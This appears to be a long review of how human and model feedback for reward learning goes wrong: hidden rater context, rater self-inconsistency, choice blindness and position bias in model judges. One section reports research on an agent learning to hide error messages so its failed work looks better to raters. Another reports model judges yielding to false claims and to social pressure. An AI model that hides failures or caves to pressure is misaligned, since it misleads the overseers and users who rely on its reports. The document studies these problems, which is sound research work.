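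0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2,

so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons go the other way, and the learner computes a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, against the grant information. Training then teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. If the information were worth only 3 more to low-income students, its average advantage would be −0.2 and leaving it out would be correct, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

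With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. With three, it can contradict both the majority and average utility. In a second example from the same paper, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from A. Answer C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But the learner ranks B first, because B's average share of the vote is 65% (40% against A and 90% against C) and A's is 60%.

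This example also shows that other options still matter when raters see only pairs. Without C in the data, A would win. Suppose instead that 60% of raters rank A above B and the rest rank B above A, and a developer adds a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. The A supporters rank the paraphrase last and the B supporters rank it second. A's average share stays at 60%, while B's rises from 40% to 70% because every rater prefers B to the paraphrase, so B overtakes A. Chatbots often produce near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues that adding a copy should leave the learned rewards unchanged, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. The remedy works only as well as the developer's measure of similarity between answers.

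Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learner still recovers the right ranking if the hidden variable adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. Average utility is also not obviously the right target. It gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, whereas the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. A developer may reasonably prefer the Borda count, but should know that using this training method means choosing it over average utility.

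Real reward models also don't meet the proof's conditions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores fits the data, training finds the closest fit, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often. The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs developers chose to show. A real reward model must also score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this restriction can lead a simple reward model to rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

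### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to detect hidden context. DPL gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In the simpler version, each answer has a mean score μ and a spread s, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that raters judge the answer by different standards. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

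To test DPL, the researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF. In the original data, the question often revealed which standard the raters had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and not from hidden context. For the simpler version of DPL, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined labels revealed the mixture, even though DPL had no record of which standard each label followed.

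They also tested whether DPL could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version of DPL did so in 13.4% when each response was judged by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. When responses were judged by their average score instead, the two versions of DPL scored the harmful response higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs, worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from judging disputed answers cautiously rather than from better estimates of their average value.

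That caution would do harm in the college example, because students disagree about the grant information and a learner that avoids disputed answers would be even more likely to leave it out. The simpler version of DPL cannot correct the average either, because under a normal distribution the answer that wins 80% of comparisons must have the higher mean. DPL can alert a developer that something is missing, but somebody still has to find out what it is and decide whose preferences should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also leave open the question of when the ranges DPL learns are accurate.

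DPL also treats the scores of the two answers as independent, although the same rater judges both and someone who likes one detailed answer will probably like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, without the IIA assumption, pairwise choices contain no information about such correlations, and argues for asking raters to pick the best of three. With pairs, the standard recipe avoids the error that Xu and colleagues found, but a learner can't tell from the choices which answers are near-duplicates.

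### When the rater lacks the facts

The students in the college example know their own incomes, but the learner does not. Lang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the AI system knows what it did and the rater sees only part of it. Both groups of researchers call their problem "partial observability", which can cause confusion.

In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics software and the rater judges its work from a log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 to the rater if the log shows the error and −3 if the agent hid it, and a skipped installation is worth 0. The rater compares two failed attempts, one with a visible error and one with an empty log. If they think there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation, they value the empty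 log at −0.3 and prefer it. The learner then rewards the agent for hiding errors. A rater who put the chance of a concealed failure above one in three would correctly prefer the attempt with the visible error.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent scores higher by making its work look better than it is. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Another of their agents installs a package, and the installation prints nothing when it succeeds. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to reassure the rater. They proved that if each situation looks the same to the rater every time it occurs, any behaviour from ordinary training that is worse than the best available must show at least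 one of these two faults.

If only the learner lacks a fact, such as a student's income or the standard a rater applied, the developer can record it. If the rater doesn't know what the agent did, recording more about the rater won't reveal it, so the developer has to show the rater more or model what the rater believed. Both problems arise when a rater stops before the last paragraph of an answer, because the rater doesn't know what the paragraph says and the learner doesn't know that the rater didn't read it.

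Modelling the rater's beliefs helps but has limits. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. A learner that knew the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. If the feedback is enough to determine what the rater values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred. But a developer would still have to know those beliefs, which can vary from person to person.

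### Asking each rater for more

Later work has confirmed that comparisons lose information about average utility, and has measured how far below the best possible average this can leave a method. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1. If each person makes one comparison and β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. The guarantee weakens as β rises, because more reliable choices carry less information about how strongly people feel. The standard recipe has a worse guarantee than Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the scores and trains a chatbot to produce answers that hold up against any alternative in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

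One way to avoid the loss is to assume that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) proved that the majority in each pair then always favours the answer with the higher average utility. Their method fits those majorities directly. In tests on simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true ranking from 12% to 8%, even though the simulation did not impose symmetry. The method would still fail in the college example, where a large group cares slightly and a small group cares a great deal.

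Another approach is to collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three, can reveal the mix of preferences in a population under certain conditions. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit on average utility still applies to the standard recipe when each person makes several comparisons, because the recipe doesn't use information about which labels came from the same person. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

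Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times each person would have to repeat the same comparison. The maximum grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the learner needs to detect. One of their methods needs only a fixed number of repeats on average, however small Δ is. Repeats help because, in the Bradley-Terry model, people who care more choose more consistently. Someone who picks the grant information nine times in ten has a score gap of about 2.2, and someone who picks it 99 times in 100 has a gap of about 4.6.

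Few datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that one release from LM Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their result also assumes that a rater makes each repeated choice independently. Someone who remembers their first answer and gives it again will look completely certain, even if they barely had a preference.

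## How often do raters contradict themselves?

Aiyer and Shao's method depends on asking the same rater the same question more than once. The answers to these repeated questions are also the most direct evidence of how consistent a rater's judgements are.

### Self-consistency and agreement between raters

Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions, while agreement between raters is how often two people give the same answer to the same item. Shvets (2026) points out in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that researchers usually compare different people at one point in time, whether they treat disagreement as an error or useful information.

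Comparing different raters' answers cannot measure how consistent each rater is. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters chose answer A, so two raters picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This rate is the same whether every rater would pick A seven times in ten, or 70 raters firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. If asked twice, however, each rater would agree with themselves 58% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second.

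More generally, suppose rater i chooses A with probability pᵢ and makes each choice independently. Then

average self-consistency − agreement between raters = 2 · Var(pᵢ),

where Var(pᵢ) is the variance of that probability across raters. The two measures are equal only if everyone has the same probability of choosing A. Agreement between raters therefore sets a lower limit on self-consistency, and the true figure could be anywhere from there to 100%.

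A stable average doesn't show that individual raters are consistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of its human data gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. A large crowd in which everyone chose option A at random 70% of the time would pass the same test, because each half would choose A about 70% of the time.

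In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score translations from 0 to 100 and included some translations twice. Under the standard procedure, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by 5.9 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 15.9. The translators could go back to earlier screens, so memory may have made each translator's scores more consistent.

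A rater can also answer the wrong question consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test, even if the developer meant something else.

### Near-repeats in two feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and scored the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

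Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat items, so the researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts rated by the same person. They used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical prompts score 1). They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

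Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, the researchers matched prompts, but they had asked people to score answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, people were scoring different answers, so their different scores don't show a contradiction.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM shows people up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. That makes up to six pairs per conversation, or up to about 48,000 across its 8,011 conversations, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt.

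Similar prompts in PluriHarms can differ in harmfulness by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts from the results. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt worse than the other in four of them. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. In their detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues count these 106 responses as consistent.

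In general, similar embeddings do not reliably indicate similar meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different embedding model and found a correlation of only 0.42 between embedding similarity and people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing.

### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types, drawing on survey research since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time, as if they had no opinion to report.

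| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
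| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or did not read carefully | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | An answer that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Use it for training |

We cannot tell from these cases how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 57% is a share of the selected contradictions, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

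The circumstances of the two ratings may also have differed. In PRISM, people scored each opening answer alongside up to three others, so a plain greeting might score much higher next to a clumsy one than next to a warmer one. In later turns, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side. If the two were identical, a rater who felt they had to pick a winner might still have scored them differently.

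The classification also depends on judgement, because the researchers had no fixed formula for choosing a label. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They labelled all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they treat this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had already reasoned that greetings give people no basis for a preference, so the pattern follows partly from their assumption. They also accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

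### Two wordings of the same request

The other three pairs of PluriHarms prompts give better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of the 281 responses to these pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less. They differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of responses and by more than 30 in 16.7%, which the researchers call strongly inconsistent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

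Strong inconsistency was much more common on some pairs than others. It occurred in 24% of responses to the reactor prompts, 22% of responses to two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 5% of responses to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In the four pairs where one prompt was worse, 7.9% of responses rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

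One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may reasonably have disagreed. On average, they scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, perhaps because some saw a real difference between causing a rapid surge and maximising output. That explanation is less convincing for the app prompts, whose averages were almost the same (48 and 49) because large differences in one direction cancelled out large differences in the other. These differences look more like instability in individual raters.

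The researchers also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of equivalent prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. The paper reports that two people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an average shift that large would normally require more than two people to change their scores substantially. The survey adds little to the PluriHarms results, and controlled experiments on presentation give stronger evidence.

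### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency biases the data toward lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If they are right, treating all raters equally would make a reward model too permissive.

For this result, the researchers measured inconsistency without using repeated items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same person's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

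But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty run from mild to extreme. One rater scores them all 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the two raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater counts as less consistent and also has a lower average on these prompts, 50 instead of 90. Neither rater has contradicted themselves, and the second may have paid more attention to the details, so the 13-point gap does not show that unstable raters are more lenient.

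The same problem affects the paper's claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and labelled each prompt harmful or harmless by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave different labels on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half changed only 17 labels, or about 11%.

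PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, and a small change in the panel is enough to flip their labels. The paper gives no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many labels flip by chance. A flipped label is not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. It could make the models worse if it removes raters who distinguish mild requests from severe ones.

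### Studies designed around repeats

A more direct approach is to ask people the same questions again and count every answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, in which only one answer used personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 73.9% of pairs (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

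If a rater picks their favourite with probability p each time, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so the rater departs from their favourite in 20% of choices, even though 32% of the repeat choices disagreed with the originals. The standard preference model, which treats raters as Boltzmann-rational, predicts this much self-contradiction when the two options' scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The calculation slightly understates p, because a rater who answered "about the same" the second time counted as disagreeing.

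Ten people is a very small sample. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The conditions also favoured stable judgments, since people judged answers to their own questions and the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially.

The largest repeat study here concerns moral choices rather than chatbot answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the details and which patient was on the left to make the repeats harder to recognise. The design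 followed *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), whose studies each had fewer than 50 participants.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The chatbot study implies a rate of 20%, at the top of that range. These rates may be lower than in ordinary rating work, because people who return for several sessions are probably more diligent than most.

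Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable both in their repeated answers and in how they weighed the patients' characteristics from session to session. Some people relied on fewer characteristics over time, but their choices alone could not show whether this reflected fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered to them.

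People can also be inconsistent within a single sitting when the form of the question changes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to four chatbots at a time and then scored and ranked the conversations. The highest-scoring conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, against 25% expected by chance. The same people were much more consistent about general principles. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though agreeing with one's own past statement is an easy test and 47% chose to edit it.

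### Could inattention explain the contradictions?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain why raters give inconsistent answers. Inconsistency persists, they report, among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. It also varies with wording and content, which random carelessness would not explain. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and better screening should solve most of the problem. They also found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency, so developers could not screen out inconsistent raters by background.

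The reply is only partly convincing. Passing an attention check shows that someone was reading at that moment, and careless errors may not be random. A distracted rater can still see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but may misjudge a technical request about a reactor. The mouse-tracking study described earlier found that skipped words clustered towards the end of answers, so inattention probably causes more errors on some items than on others.

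The kidney study more strongly supports the view that inattention only partly explains why raters contradict themselves. Everyone in its analysis had passed every attention check, yet they still changed their answers. People who took longer over the repeated comparisons were also slightly less consistent, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty. If carelessness were the main cause, we would expect faster people to be less consistent.

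### Which tasks give stable answers?

Answers are most stable when a rule determines them. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart. The expert had no record of earlier decisions but assigned the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and the same links between words 100% of the time. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, since formulaic phrases are the easiest to analyse consistently.

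A rater can be consistent on one part of a task but not on another. Shvets had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then do it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels in every myth. The two readings went through much the same roles but started them one step apart, so the expert seems to have kept a similar view of the story but changed their mind about where each role began.

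When no rule settles the answer, raters are more consistent if one option is better in nearly every respect. In the kidney study, people were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the characteristics were split more evenly, because the answer then depended on how much weight they gave each one at the time. A choice between an accurate answer and a kind one likewise depends on how much weight the rater gives to accuracy and kindness at the time.

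This is a problem for human feedback, which developers rely on most where no rule settles the answer. Better instructions may help, but Zouhar and colleagues found that they improved agreement between people more than self-consistency. When they added a tutorial and described what each range of scores meant, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The difference between one translator's own two scores fell only from 5.9 to 5.5, a change within the margin of error.

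Developers could measure self-consistency in their own data at modest cost by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250 to the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify people who answer almost at random but not to rank the rest. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true self-consistency is 80% could easily score from 70% to 90%.

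## What in the presentation changes a rater's answer?

Repeating an item can show that a rater's answer changes, but not why. To find a cause, researchers keep the two answers being judged the same and change one thing about the presentation or procedure, such as the order of those answers or the kind of judgement they ask for.

### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset described earlier. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. That answer had no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

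Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. This is close to the result of a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of swaps. Psychologists call missing such swaps "choice blindness".

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this explanation as "specific and accurate".

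Wu used language models to sort the explanations by content and checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21%), the explanation drew on the answer the person had rejected. In 69 cases (34.5%), it matched the answer they had originally chosen. In 71 cases (35.5%), it was too vague to match either.

The 42 cases are the best evidence that raters have limited access to their own reasons. In these cases, people sincerely or carelessly defended a choice they had not made, citing details that cannot have been their reasons for the original choice. The 69 cases are more ambiguous because those people seem to have remembered something about their real choice. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so, since nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

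The swap came after the vote, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. A person can choose an answer for a good reason and still not notice when a different one replaces it, especially if the two are similar in quality, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. To find out whether the original choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask participants to choose again. The experiment does give developers reason to distrust explanations that raters write after choosing, because a fluent explanation can fit either answer.

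### Model judges and reversed labels

Developers often replace raters with language models, known as model judges. Wu asked fifteen of them to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each judge that it had preferred the answer it had not chosen and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

This was an easier test than the one people took, because each judge's choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When the judges' first reply contained only a letter, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still made almost no mistakes.

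Wu also tried social pressure. This time the experimenter described the judge's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the judge reconsider. Among the thirteen judges with usable data, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. Such a high rate looks like deference because the experimenter gave no argument, although a second opinion can be relevant information in itself.

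To see how wrong labels affect training, Wu reversed up to half of the HH-RLHF labels at random and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

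The preference model explains why accuracy is so insensitive. If 80% of raters choose A and 30% of all labels are then reversed at random, A still receives

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

of the votes. The score gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, but A stays ahead. Accuracy only records which answer is ahead.

Errors concentrated on close pairs did more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. These experiments measure how much damage wrong labels would do, but don't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice.

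### Scoring against comparing

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's apparent preferences can depend on whether they choose between options or price them. They used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. For example, a safe bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (an average of $3.95), and a risky one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (an average of $3.94). Many people chose the safe bet when comparing the two, but put a higher price on the risky one when they valued each bet separately.

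In a preference reversal, people put a higher price on a risky bet than on a safer one, but pick the safer one when asked to choose between them. A common explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. No single score for each bet fits both the prices and the choices, so which bet a learner ranks first depends on which kind of answer it was trained on.

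*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for something similar in feedback on language models. People scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The results for 500 pairs follow.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
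| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. In most of those disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

Ordinary inconsistency could explain many of these reversals. In the small repeat study of ChatGPT answers described earlier, people failed to repeat their own choice in 32% of pairs, even though the procedure hadn't changed. Bansal and colleagues collected scores and comparisons independently, and they refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that different people may have done the two tasks. If so, some reversals reflect differences in taste between annotators.

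Reversals in a consistent direction would be stronger evidence, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, where participants mostly reversed in favour of the bet with the larger prize. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters gave denser answers higher scores but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers. But in one of their examples, the denser answer won the comparison and lost points for its density when scored.

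Whether people score answers or compare them can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared the picked answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage.

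In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same raters scored both answers from 1 to 5 and then said which was better. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. When the two scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, which is possible because two answers can both deserve a 3 when one is slightly better. The correlation probably overstates how well the methods agree in general, since raters chose immediately after scoring. The researchers also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarded the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement.

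Comparing two answers gives finer information about a rater's preferences than scoring each on a short scale. It can also show the rater something that the first answer left out. A rater who lowers their opinion of the first answer as a result is not responding to a frame. The procedure acts as a frame only when it changes the verdict without telling the rater anything relevant, as asking people to price bets seems to do.

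Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on model judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs that four open models had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite changed the preferred answer in about 35% of pairs when the models compared the two answers with each other, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The paper concludes that scores are less affected by irrelevant style.

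Scores may also be less sensitive to everything, including real differences. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the models answers of equal quality, the models gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a clearer case among judges of recorded speech. One judge gave identical scores to about 85% of pairs that differed only in added silence, but in direct comparisons it chose the recording with extra silence just 7% of the time, so it had a strong preference that its scores mostly did not show.

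### The order of the answers

Order is the clearest example of a frame. Wu cites a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Raters of chatbot answers seem much less affected by the order of the answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in ten Indian languages, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the answers in the opposite order. The verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average, and neither position had a clear advantage. Some of the chatbots wrote the languages well and others badly, so one answer may have been obviously better in many of these comparisons, which would make order less likely to change the verdict.

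In the HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may have made a stronger impression, but also that better models may have written more of the second answers. We can't separate these explanations without showing raters the same answers in the opposite order. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in seven languages, favored the first answer instead. When they picked a winner, they chose the first answer 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. That could also reflect which models' answers appeared first.

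The evidence about model judges is much stronger, because researchers can easily get every verdict in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve judges and five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. On average, the judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the answer shown first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the answer shown second both times in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, a judge declared a tie in one order but not in the other.

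| Judge | Kept its verdict after the swap | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Judges differ widely, and the small models lower the average. The three strongest judges in the table kept at least 83% of their verdicts, and developers have since released more capable models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found the same pattern in three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The smallest chose the same position after a swap 56% of the time, and the largest 18%.

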